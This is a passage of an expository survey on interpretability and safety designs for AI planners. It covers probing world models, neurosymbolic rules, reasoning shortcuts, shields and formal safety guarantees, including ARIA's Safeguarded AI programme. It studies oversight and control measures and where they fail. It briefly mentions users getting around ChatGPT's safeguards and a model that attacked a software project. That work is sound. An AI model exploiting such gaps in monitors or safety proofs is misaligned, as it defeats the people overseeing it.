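Bush and colleagues found out why in 2025. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the level, the direction from which the player would later step onto it and the direction in which a box would later leave it. With these probes, they could read whole routes from the network's internal state before the player had moved, and the routes improved as the network kept computing. When they wrote a different route into the internal state, the player tended to follow it, so the plans guided the network's behaviour.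 The network's planning resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a network of this kind with about 1.3 million parameters. Some groups of its internal numbers represent moves in a particular direction, and other parts of the network extend these moves into paths. The size of the numbers acts like a value estimate, because it determines which of two conflicting paths the network keeps. The network developed rough equivalents of a world model, a value estimate and a search, though it tracks each box separately and each layer has its own version of the plan.

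Language models also plan. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose possible rhyme words before writing a line of verse. When they suppressed the word it had chosen, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme.

These findings weaken the idea that each component of a planner does only the job it was designed for. If a hospital robot used a learned policy to propose plans, the policy might also plan internally, towards whatever its training had rewarded. An inspector who checked only the cost function and the built-in search would miss this. But the findings also weaken the claim that one large network is impossible to understand, because researchers read plans from networks that nobody had designed to be readable. Sokoban's small grid made this easier, because the researchers could guess in advance that squares and directions would matter. The right variables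 for a hospital would be harder to guess.

### What researchers find in learned world models

Chess and Sokoban have named pieces and exact rules, but a world model that learns from images has to learn to pick out objects in the first place.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two models that simulate Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, probes on the models' internal states predicted the paddle's position almost perfectly, but so did probes on the raw pixels. The ball is a better test because probes on the pixels failed to locate it. Probes on the internal states accounted for 81% to 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and about 58% in its vertical position. Zhang also pushed IRIS's internal state in the directions the probes had found, and larger pushes changed its predictions more. This is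 weak evidence that IRIS uses the ball's position, since Zhang reports no comparison with pushes in random directions.

Some functions occupy a very small part of a network. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) reports subnetworks for storing and using memories that kept the agent's full performance with as little as 0.16% of its parameters. Edits based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. An engineer might use such a method to correct a robot's bad habit if someone had already noticed the habit.

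Models of real video look less tidy. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2's encoder and a similar model using pairs of videos in which one was physically impossible, for example because an object vanished. Probes on V-JEPA 2's early layers could hardly tell the possible videos from the impossible ones better than chance. About a third of the way through the network, the probes' accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%.

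Joseph and colleagues then made videos of a single rolling ball to find out how the encoder represents direction. Direction is one angle, so a physics program could store it as one number. The encoder used roughly 40 to 50 independent features, and up to 80 near the output. When the researchers tried to change the direction by adjusting one feature, the result was more than 80 degrees off target, but adjusting all of them together brought the error below half a degree. In language models, by contrast, researchers can often control behaviour as complex as refusing a request by adjusting a single feature.

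The encoder also doesn't seem to have one general store of physical facts. Its features for direction and for impossible events were nearly unrelated, with an average angle of 69 degrees between them (90 degrees would mean they had nothing in common). An engineer who found the robot's features for a trolley's direction couldn't assume that the robot used the same ones to predict collisions.

Physical information was easiest to read in the middle layers and harder towards the output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports the same for models that generate video, and *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found a similar pattern in three kinds of video model. This is inconvenient for planners like the one in *V-JEPA 2*, which work with the encoder's output.

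Developers may be able to train models whose internal numbers are easier to interpret. *LpWM* (2026) describes a world model in which most of the latent numbers are zero at any moment. Which numbers are nonzero indicates the kind of situation the system is in, and their sizes give the details. On a block-pushing task, its success rate was also up to 57% higher than that of a comparable model without this restriction, when both used medium-sized predictors. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) shows that a related training method can recover the true variables behind what it observes, up to a rotation, if those variables are independent and follow bell curves. In a hospital, though, the variables are rarely independent, since crowding, noise and late deliveries tend to increase together.

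### Ruthenis's case for reading the world model

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment, argued in 2023 that understanding an AI's world model would be enough to align it. Ruthenis imagines tools that let people read and edit everything an advanced AI knows, but not its plans or motives. Developers could then find a concept such as the patient's wellbeing in the world model and build a new system whose objective refers to it, which would solve the pointers problem. Ruthenis suspects that "human values" may be too muddled to find as a single concept, and has more hope for narrower ones, such as doing what people mean or accepting correction.

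Ruthenis gives several reasons to start with the world model. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the model's concepts should resemble human ones. The model should also store facts in a consistent format, because many other parts of the AI have to look things up in it. People who worked out that format might then be able to read the whole model, whereas they would have to decipher an AI's habits and motives one by one. An AI that keeps learning also needs ways to add, merge and remove concepts, which people could perhaps use too.

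The evidence for a consistent format is mixed, as Ruthenis acknowledges. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but didn't mention the tower when it wrote about Rome. Ruthenis expects more capable systems to integrate their knowledge, because a plan with distant effects can depend on almost any fact. The separate features for direction and impossible events in V-JEPA 2 are some evidence against this view, though that encoder wasn't trained to serve a planner with many different goals.

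Readers objected that two systems with the same concepts can have very different goals. Ruthenis agreed, and said this is why the plan is to build a new system around the world model rather than infer the old system's goals from it. The reply is reasonable, but it means dropping the assumption that understanding a planner's components reveals its goal.

A more serious objection was that, depending on how it was trained, a world model may contain several versions of a concept that all roughly match the human one, or no good version. A perfect reading tool might show separate variables for whether a patient is well, looks well or is well in the nurses' opinion, but people would still have to choose the right one. The commenter concluded that developers need to influence how the model learns its concepts, not only interpret them afterwards. One proposal in the comments goes further. Developers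 would use AI tools to help build a world model that people understand, then train a new policy whose only information about the world comes from that model.

### Compact model or "massive unlabeled data structure"

Steven Byrnes and a reader, Valentin Forch, argued over a similar proposal in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Forch suggested that developers keep the part of a brain-like AI that models the world, discard the part that pursues goals, and use the model with conventional planning methods. Forch admitted that such a model wouldn't be fully transparent, but said it should be easier to understand than a world model and a policy mixed together in one network.

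Byrnes replied that calling it "not an open book" was an understatement, because it would be a "massive unlabeled data structure". His example had 10 million numbered nodes and a billion links, each representing how strongly one node implies another. One link might mean that a brand of tyre often comes with a particular style of hubcap, but it would have no label to show this. A plan would be a list of a few thousand nodes, and Byrnes asked how anyone could tell from that list whether the plan would kill 200 million people.

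Forch answered that far fewer than 100 high-level nodes would be active at once, much as a person can imagine only a few things at a time. Engineers could identify these nodes by checking which ones stay the same when the input changes slightly. They could also simulate a policy inside the world model and discard it if it did something terrible. A policy that passed could then run at full speed.

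Byrnes also objects that the model would keep changing. He estimates that a person consults and edits their world model about five times a second. At that rate, an AI would make 432,000 edits a day, and a company that paused to study them would lose to a competitor that didn't.

Neither of them had experimental evidence, but later work on video models bears on their dispute. An encoder that spreads the direction of one ball over 40 or more features is closer to Byrnes's description than to Forch's. *LpWM* suggests that training can bring a model closer to Forch's description, at least for simple tasks. Forch's test would also be much more useful for a system that stops learning after the test. A hospital could freeze its delivery robot's world model, simulate a policy in thousands of difficult situations and repeat the test after each update. Freezing the model would handicap an AI scientist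 much more. In either case, the simulation would show only the harms that the world model predicts and engineers can recognise.

### Which tools need language

Researchers developed many interpretability tools on language models, and not all of them would work on a planner that never learned from text.

| Tool | Does it need language? | What it would need in a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for one fact | No | Examples that people have labelled |
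| Changing internal numbers and rerunning the network | No | A test that shows what the change did |
| Sparse features | No, but words help people to label them | Camera images that activate each feature |
| Study of single neurons | No | Camera images that activate each neuron |
| Translating activations into English | Yes | Latent states paired with descriptions |

Sparse features are the most widely used alternative to probes, because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. A second network learns to rebuild the first network's internal numbers *x* (its activations) from a large dictionary of directions *d*:

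$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

This method doesn't require text. In a language model, researchers work out what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. In a hospital robot, they could look at camera images instead. To interpret a state that the planner only predicted, they could train a decoder to turn it into an image, as *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) did for states that LeWM had encoded. Images are sometimes harder to label than text. A feature that responds to 20 images of patients in bed may represent patients, beds, stillness or blue blankets.

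Researchers turned to sparse features largely because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Two results from late 2026 give reason to doubt this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. If this is generally true, engineers could often study neurons directly, without training a dictionary.

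This would remove one supposed advantage of planners, since a single large network would be less tangled than people thought. It might help with planners too. Joseph and colleagues found neurons in V-JEPA 2 that each respond most strongly to motion in one direction, which makes them easy to describe. But adjusting the circular pattern these neurons form together did not reliably change the direction the encoder represented. So an engineer can understand what each neuron responds to without knowing how to correct the robot's mistake.

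Tools that translate activations into English depend most on text. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues described "activation oracles", language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An overseer can ask in plain words what information the activations contain, and the answer may include information missing from the model's written output. This works well between language models partly because the translator already has most of the concepts it needs to describe and words for them. A planner trained on video would have no words for its concepts, so engineers would have to train the translator on latent states that people had described.

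Like the translator of a plan trace, it might produce a plausible description from its own knowledge. To avoid this, *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) sorted V-JEPA 2's internal states into eight arbitrary symbols instead of describing them in words. The symbols differed reliably between types of action but carried at most 0.117 bits of information about the type, out of a possible 3 bits for eight symbols. They also had no meaning until someone examined the videos behind them.

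Engineers who want descriptions in English could check the translator with the same test that swaps patients for empty wheelchairs. If the translator still mentions patients, a probe trained on labelled examples of both scenes can help show whether the encoder failed to distinguish them or the translator misreported what was encoded.

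## Symbolic modules and what their symbols refer to

Unlike a planner trained on video, a symbolic module starts with rules that someone wrote using words such as "patient", "drawer" and "prescription" before the system had any data from a hospital ward. Engineers can read those rules and change one without retraining a network. How much this helps depends on grounding, the link between a symbol such as "patient" and the people it is supposed to stand for.

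### Where the rules sit

Engineers can put the rules after a network that reads the scene, in a tool that a language model calls, in the world model itself, or in a filter on the system's actions. An inspector can see different things in each case.

In the oldest of these designs, a network turns an image into symbols and a reasoner applies rules to them. Suppose the hospital robot must wait whenever a person or a closed door is ahead. The network gives a probability to each combination of facts *c* in an image *x*, and the reasoner adds up the combinations from which the rules *K* lead to an answer *y*:

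$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,(c,y)\ \text{satisfies}\ K} p(c \mid x)$$

If the network gives 90% to a closed door and 20% to a person, and treats the two as independent, the probability of waiting is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 92%. An inspector can read the rule, both probabilities and the arithmetic, but can't see why the network gave the closed door 90%. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that some systems use the rules only as a penalty during training. These systems need less memory after training, but nothing then prevents them from giving an answer that breaks a rule.

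When a language model calls a solver or a proof checker, an inspector can read the formal statement and the checked result. Similarly, in DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network proposes steps and the Lean proof checker accepts or rejects them. The proof doesn't show why the network chose a particular step. Translating a request from ordinary language into a formal statement can also introduce errors. If a nurse says "no insulin for anyone who has skipped lunch" and the model writes a formula about patients who have no lunch order, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong rule.

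The rules can also be the world model. WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, is an agent that uses a language model to write a Python program predicting the effects of actions. When a prediction fails, the language model revises the program. PoE-World followed in 2025 and combines many small programs, each describing one regularity:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) \propto \prod_i p_i(s' \mid s, a)^{w_i}$$

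Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *s′* the next state and *w* the learned weight of each program. One program might state that a ball keeps moving, and another that it bounces off walls. Also in 2025, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn the written rules of games into programs, then used those programs to search over moves. In nine of ten games, this method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly.

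Such a model has a large advantage over a latent state for planning, because the cost function can refer to a variable named "distance to patient". Engineers can also correct a false prediction by editing a line of code. But PoE-World received lists of objects and their positions. A hospital robot would need a neural network to produce such lists from its camera images, and that network would be as opaque as any other.

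### The case for explicit rules

In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025) proposes a repeated cycle for people to correct a network's reasoning while it is still learning. The steps are to extract rules from the partly trained network, reason about them formally, put the corrected rules into a smaller network, and continue training.

Logic would also give people a more exact way to state what they want. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, use it to state a fairness rule:

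$$\forall x, y:\ \mathrm{Risk}(x) = \mathrm{Risk}(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(G(x) \leftrightarrow G(y)\bigr)$$

The rule requires that any two people with the same risk get the same outcome *G*. The system measures how closely a network complies, and further training increases its compliance. A hospital could similarly require that equally urgent patients get equal priority, then measure how often its robot complies.

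The approach depends on extracting rules that describe the network accurately, a property researchers call fidelity. If the rules match the network in 99% of cases and the robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, they misdescribe about ten decisions a day, quite possibly the unusual ones. d'Avila Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck and says it may be impossible for networks as large as language models. He also argues that errors accumulate in a chain of thought but not in a chain of logical rules. His claim about chains of thought has the same weakness as LeCun's version, because language models can recover from their errors.

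The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long pointed to a different weakness: a language model can state a rule and then break it. In 2025 he gave the example of models that recited the rules of chess and still attempted illegal moves. A program that checks every move against explicit rules can't play an illegal one, even if its neural network outputs it. In a 2023 paper with Douglas Lenat, who founded the knowledge base Cyc, Marcus argued that explicit knowledge makes AI more trustworthy because people can audit each step of an inference and the source of each fact. The chess examples are old by now, but the model that attacked a real software project in July 2026 showed the same weakness.

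In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues compare systems by how explicit their reasoning is, what assurances they offer, how well people can exchange information with them, and how they learn. They find that more explicit reasoning tends to permit stronger assurances. They also find that people can easily give DeepMind's systems new rules or lemmas, but that these systems can't explain their own choices. They point out that industrial products already surround neural networks with ordinary code that enforces requirements. The term "neurosymbolic AI" therefore partly describes existing practice, though these ad hoc combinations come with few guarantees.

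*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a regulation changes, engineers can edit a rule at once, whereas retraining a network is expensive and may damage something else it has learned. For a hospital that changes its drug policy twice a year, being able to edit rules quickly may be the most useful property of a symbolic module.

### Shielding, step by step

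A shield is a filter that stops a system from taking actions that could break a stated rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that can be applied to the hospital robot. Suppose a corridor ends at a bed, with a line on the floor that the robot must never cross. Every second, the robot chooses a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per second and keeps it until the next choice. It can change speed by at most 1 metre per second each time.

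1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold over time. Here it is **G**(*d* ≥ 0), meaning that the distance to the line is always at least zero.
2. They write a coarse model of how the robot moves, such as the limits on its speed. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule.
3. A program marks every state that breaks the rule. Working backwards, it also marks every state from which the robot can't be certain of avoiding a marked one.
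4. While the robot runs, the shield removes any action that could lead to a marked state. The robot chooses freely among the rest.

When the robot is 5 metres from the line and moving at 2 metres per second, it has three options:

| Next speed | Distance left after one second | Further distance needed to stop | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 4 m | 0 m | Allow |
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 1 m | Allow |
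| 3 m/s | 2 m | 3 m | Remove |

At 3 metres per second, the robot would be 2 metres short of the line after one second and would not yet have broken the rule. But it would then need at least 3 metres to stop, so it could no longer avoid crossing.

The shield also accounts for events outside the system's control. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 2 litres could flow in each second while nothing flows out, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

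The shield provably removes no more actions than it has to, given its model. It doesn't depend on how the controller chooses actions, so the same shield could filter the actions of a planner or a language model. In simulations, an unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed.

But the proof holds only if the world behaves as the model predicts. When the program works backwards, it counts any event that contradicts the model as a success for the robot. If a wet floor doubles the braking distance, the guarantee no longer applies. The experiments also gave the shield perfect information. In a submarine game, for example, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers directly from the simulator.

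A strict shield can be too cautious as well. If a patient could step out of any doorway at any moment in its model, the shield may keep the robot from ever leaving the pharmacy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) instead concerns guarantees about the probability of breaking a rule in a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of decisions with uncertain results. Any shield protects only against harms that its rules cover.

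### Names that do no work

Many AI safety researchers doubt that explicit symbols help as much as they seem to. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a much-discussed forum post, gives the main reason. Its example is a textbook diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinklers, which make a pavement wet and slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but the calculations never use them. If someone replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, the model would give the same answers, but readers would no longer know what it described.

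By this argument, interpretability means finding out what an internal variable corresponds to in the world, and the variable's name doesn't establish that. If engineers rename the hospital robot's "patient ahead" variable to "x17", the robot behaves exactly as before. To find out whether the variable tracks patients, they have to run the same tests they would run on a neuron. The post even suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because its lack of labels at least accurately reflects how little we know.

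Commenters objected that the title goes too far, because a model with 5 unlabelled parts is plainly easier to understand than one with 5,000, though a trillion parts are hardly easier than a quadrillion. Another commenter argued that structure helps even without labels. Researchers would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network was performing a known kind of inference on a large table of facts, and with a symbolic system they would know this from the start. The post's writer partly accepted this argument. It is a good reason to expect symbolic systems to be easier to inspect, but it concerns how they reason rather than what their symbols mean.

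The neglect also has a practical reason. A safer design would change little unless it caught up with language models or their developers adopted it, and critics don't think anyone has yet found a neurosymbolic design that is much safer.

### Reasoning shortcuts

The problem with names matters because training often fails to give symbols their intended meanings. Marconato and colleagues explain that labelling every fact in every image is expensive, so developers usually label only the final answer and leave the network to learn the symbols. This can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives right answers that obey the rules but assigns the wrong meanings to the symbols.

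The smallest case has two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The training label records only whether the two digits differ, and the system has a correct rule for comparing them. Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Digits in the images | Label: do they differ? | What the network reads | The system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | No | 1 and 1 | No |
| 0 and 1 | Yes | 1 and 0 | Yes |
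| 1 and 0 | Yes | 0 and 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 1 | No | 0 and 0 | No |

The system gives the right answer every time, even though the network misreads every digit. More examples of the same kind can't correct this, because they all fit the swapped reading as well as the correct one.

It is possible to count the readings that fit. If *M* combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, the network can confuse them with one another in *M* to the power *M* ways. Multiplying over all the answers *y* gives

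$$\text{readings that fit} = \prod_y M_y^{M_y}$$

Here two combinations produce each answer, so 2² × 2² = 16 readings fit the answers, and 15 of them are wrong. If developers make the same network read each image separately, only the correct reading and the swap remain.

In a driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Three of the four combinations mean stop, and a network can report any of these three in place of another without changing the decision, so 3³ = 27 readings of the symbols fit the rule. Adding stop signs to the rule raises the number to 7⁷, or 823,543. A network that reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian still makes the car stop correctly every time, so testing its driving would not reveal the error.

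The mistake surfaces when the rules change, and easily edited rules are a main attraction of these systems. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive at pedestrians. The hospital robot could fail in the same way if it learned only when to wait and confused people with closed doors. It would behave well until the hospital added a rule that robots may push doors open during a fire.

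The system's explanations would be wrong before that. Asked why it stopped for a pedestrian, the car would report a red light. (A formal proof that it always stops for pedestrians would be about whatever the network calls a pedestrian.)

### How common shortcuts are

The number of possible wrong readings doesn't measure how often training produces them. Marconato and colleagues say that this rate is hard to estimate for real applications, though many studies have found shortcuts in systems trained in standard ways. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), the well-known system DeepProbLog learned wrong symbols on a three-digit version of the task above. A network in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) learned shortcuts from adding handwritten digits, then failed when its symbols were reused to multiply the same digits.

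Accuracy on the final task can be a useful guide under the right conditions. Suppose that one network reads *k* images separately, and that a row of identical symbols always gives a different answer from a row of any other identical symbol. As the error rate on answers approaches zero, the error rate on symbols is then at most roughly proportional to its *k*th root:

$$\text{symbol error} \;\lesssim\; C\,(\text{answer error})^{1/k}$$

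With two images and a constant *C* of 1, an error rate of 1% on answers would still allow 10% on symbols. Adding two digits meets the condition, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums. Asking whether two digits differ does not meet it, so a system could answer every question correctly and still misread every symbol.

### Remedies

Reasoning shortcuts are mainly a danger for unlabelled symbols, so the surest remedy is to label some symbols directly. In the two-digit case with a shared network, a single image labelled "0" rules out the swap. A hospital could label pictures of patients, doors and drawers, and a robot trained on enough of them would largely avoid the problem. Pretraining on captioned images should also help networks apply the symbol "patient" more accurately from the start, which is one way the natural-language prior could help a neurosymbolic system.

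Better questions can achieve the same result with less effort. Asking for the sum of two digits instead of whether they differ removes the swap. Choosing the right examples also helps. If a system learns only that 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training set leaves only the correct reading.

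Developers can also require the network to redraw each image from its symbols. This catches a network that reads 5 and 2 as the same digit, because the shared symbol doesn't specify which one to draw. It doesn't catch a network that swaps the symbols for 5 and 2, because the swap loses no information. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, DeepProbLog still learned a shortcut with this requirement, even though it could redraw its input.

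Recent work has tried to make remedies for reasoning shortcuts easier to apply and to detect the shortcuts earlier. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) ties symbols to prototypes, or representative examples. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put rules and constraints into a single matrix that a network can learn through. They found that how developers connect the rules to the network strongly affects whether shortcuts appear.

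*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the equal roles of pedestrians and red lights. It also shows that a natural check can miss some shortcuts, because several symbols may be able to trade places in a longer cycle even when the rules appear to tell them apart. The program countrss can count the possible shortcuts before anyone trains a network, but the number of readings it has to consider grows extremely fast, from 256 for two yes-or-no facts to about 17 million for three and more than 10⁴⁸ for five.

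Where shortcuts remain possible, developers can at least make a system uncertain about the affected symbols. They could train several networks to give correct answers but map inputs to symbols differently. If half of the networks detect a person and half a closed door, the robot should ask a nurse before following a rule that treats the two differently. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez propose that people query and correct the network's concepts, which should work when a person can tell the right answer from an image.

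For any of these systems, testers should check the symbols as well as the actions. They could show the hospital robot a person in an open doorway, then a closed door with nobody near it. The robot should wait both times, but its log should record a different reason each time.

### Whether rules stay readable as they multiply

A pharmacist can read ten rules about drawers, but symbolic systems can be much larger. Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984, contains tens of millions of facts and rules. Reading 25 million rules at ten seconds each would take about 35 working years, and those rules form more than 300 trillion pairs that might interact. Each inference is still easy to follow because it uses only a small part of the collection. But with that many rules, the pharmacist would have to rely on a search program to check that no combination would ever unlock the wrong drawer.

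Participants in the discussion of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* disagreed about whether a symbolic model of the whole world could stay readable. One, who works on such models, pointed to the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software, which teams build and improve even though each is too large for any one person to understand. Another replied, much as Byrnes did to Forch, that such a model might be a billion times more complicated than today's examples, in which case nobody would have time to name its parts.

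Language models have since made naming much easier. In WorldCoder, a language model names the variables as it writes the program. But the model's name for a variable is also only a guess about what the variable tracks, and a sensible name may discourage people from checking. Evidence about human readers is also limited. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain neural networks, and found that few had tested the explanations on people.

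A short program can also hide a lot of complexity. HOUDINI, a 2018 system, searches for programs that combine small neural networks using standard operations, such as applying one network to every item in a list. A line that counts the patients in a set of images would be clear, but the network that identifies the patients would be as hard to read as it would be on its own.

Machine proofs can be reliable even when they are far too long for anyone to read. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a solver to settle a problem about colouring whole numbers. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, but another program could check it. Someone who trusts the checker needs to read only the statement and its definitions, as with the Lean version of the 3-SAT result.

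A hospital could likewise accept a million-line proof that a drawer opens only after the robot has scanned a matching wristband, but someone would still have to read the definition of "matching". If the definition compares only surnames, the robot could give a patient insulin meant for someone else with the same surname, even if the proof is correct.

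## Safety proofs and predictors without goals

Even a machine-checked proof about a drawer lock depends on the definitions and assumptions behind it. Researchers in two programmes accept this limit and try to make AI safer with explicit models of the world. Guaranteed safe AI uses such a model to prove that a system's actions are acceptable. Scientist AI estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, so that a separate program can block the action. Either method could check a language-model agent as well as a planner.

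### What a safety proof covers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, in a form that others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The evidence can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or a limit on the chance that it does:

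$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \delta$$

Here *M* is the world model, π is the system's way of choosing actions, and δ is the accepted risk. The left side is the probability of harm in the model, so the bound applies to a real hospital only as far as the model describes that hospital accurately.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss serious faults. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The bridge example supports good models more than formal proofs, since engineers also rely on measured materials and generous safety margins.

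Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide, from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (a specification proved for every possible world). A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. The learned world model in *V-JEPA 2* would be at level 1, so a planner's own world model is a poor basis for a proof. A program that predicts the effects of actions would be a better basis, and language models can already write such programs. A language model that writes one may contribute more to a planner's safety than the planner's own predictions do.

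### A proved bound that fails

Suppose the hospital wants to limit the chance that its robot gives a patient insulin prescribed for someone else.

1. The specification allows this in at most one delivery in a million.
2. In the world model, the robot stops at the wrong bed in at most 1 delivery in 1,000. When it does, the scanner accepts the wrong wristband at most 1 time in 10,000.
3. The verifier proves that the robot's software never opens a drawer without a successful scan. In the model, a patient can therefore get the wrong insulin only if both errors happen:

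$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The proved risk is ten times lower than the specification requires, but the model omits typing errors. When a doctor enters an insulin order into the wrong patient's record, the robot takes the insulin to the patient named in that record, the wristband matches, and the drawer opens. If doctors make this mistake on 1 insulin order in 2,000, the true risk is also about 1 in 2,000, which is 5,000 times the proved limit.

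The proof is correct, and the software behaves as proved. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the model to cover all effects relevant to the specification, so this system wouldn't qualify as guaranteed safe. But no proof can show that the engineers included every relevant effect. Asking a ward nurse to review the model would be more likely than running a proof checker to reveal that it omits typing errors.

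### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson developed this objection in a 2024 essay, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety". He argued that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, that the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data.

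They reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose engineers prove that a system is safe for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The chance that the system really is safe throughout is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each delivery counts as a step and ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% for 1,000 deliveries and 37% for 10,000. The formula has the same form as LeCun's calculation about errors in language models, but here it gives a minimum, and a modelling error often does no harm. However, ε is itself an estimate, and a hospital that had never noticed the typing errors would probably set it too low.

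Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow as easily as they suggest, because the AI's knowledge might be in a form that people can't audit, and ruling out every harmful plan is harder than finding one that works. Their last and stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets other people find and dispute them.

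People are the hardest part of a hospital to model. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model used as a guardrail has to include the human social world, because many unintended consequences of AI occur there. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do, and the verifier can check that the system is safe for all of them. This makes the proof more trustworthy, but a very broad set can make the robot too cautious to be useful, as with shields.

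### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple started it in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He also wanted to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

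The programme has since narrowed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had cancelled the programme's machine-learning arm because AI was advancing so fast that ordinary models would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing projects continue, including one that is developing models of pharmaceutical supply chains.

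Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she concedes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and makes cybersecurity the first priority. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight security projects share £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices.

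Formal verification has a good record in security. In an earlier American programme, attackers tried persistently to break into real systems, including a helicopter, but failed to compromise the formally verified components. Software is easier to verify than a hospital because a program is already a formal object, though the proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware.

ARIA attributes the change to fast AI progress and shifts in politics, so it isn't evidence that guarantees fail in the physical world. But the programme will now produce less evidence about whether they work there. A verified barrier around an AI agent would be useful whatever the agent's architecture, so success in cybersecurity would not be a reason to prefer planners to language models.

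### What cheaper proofs change

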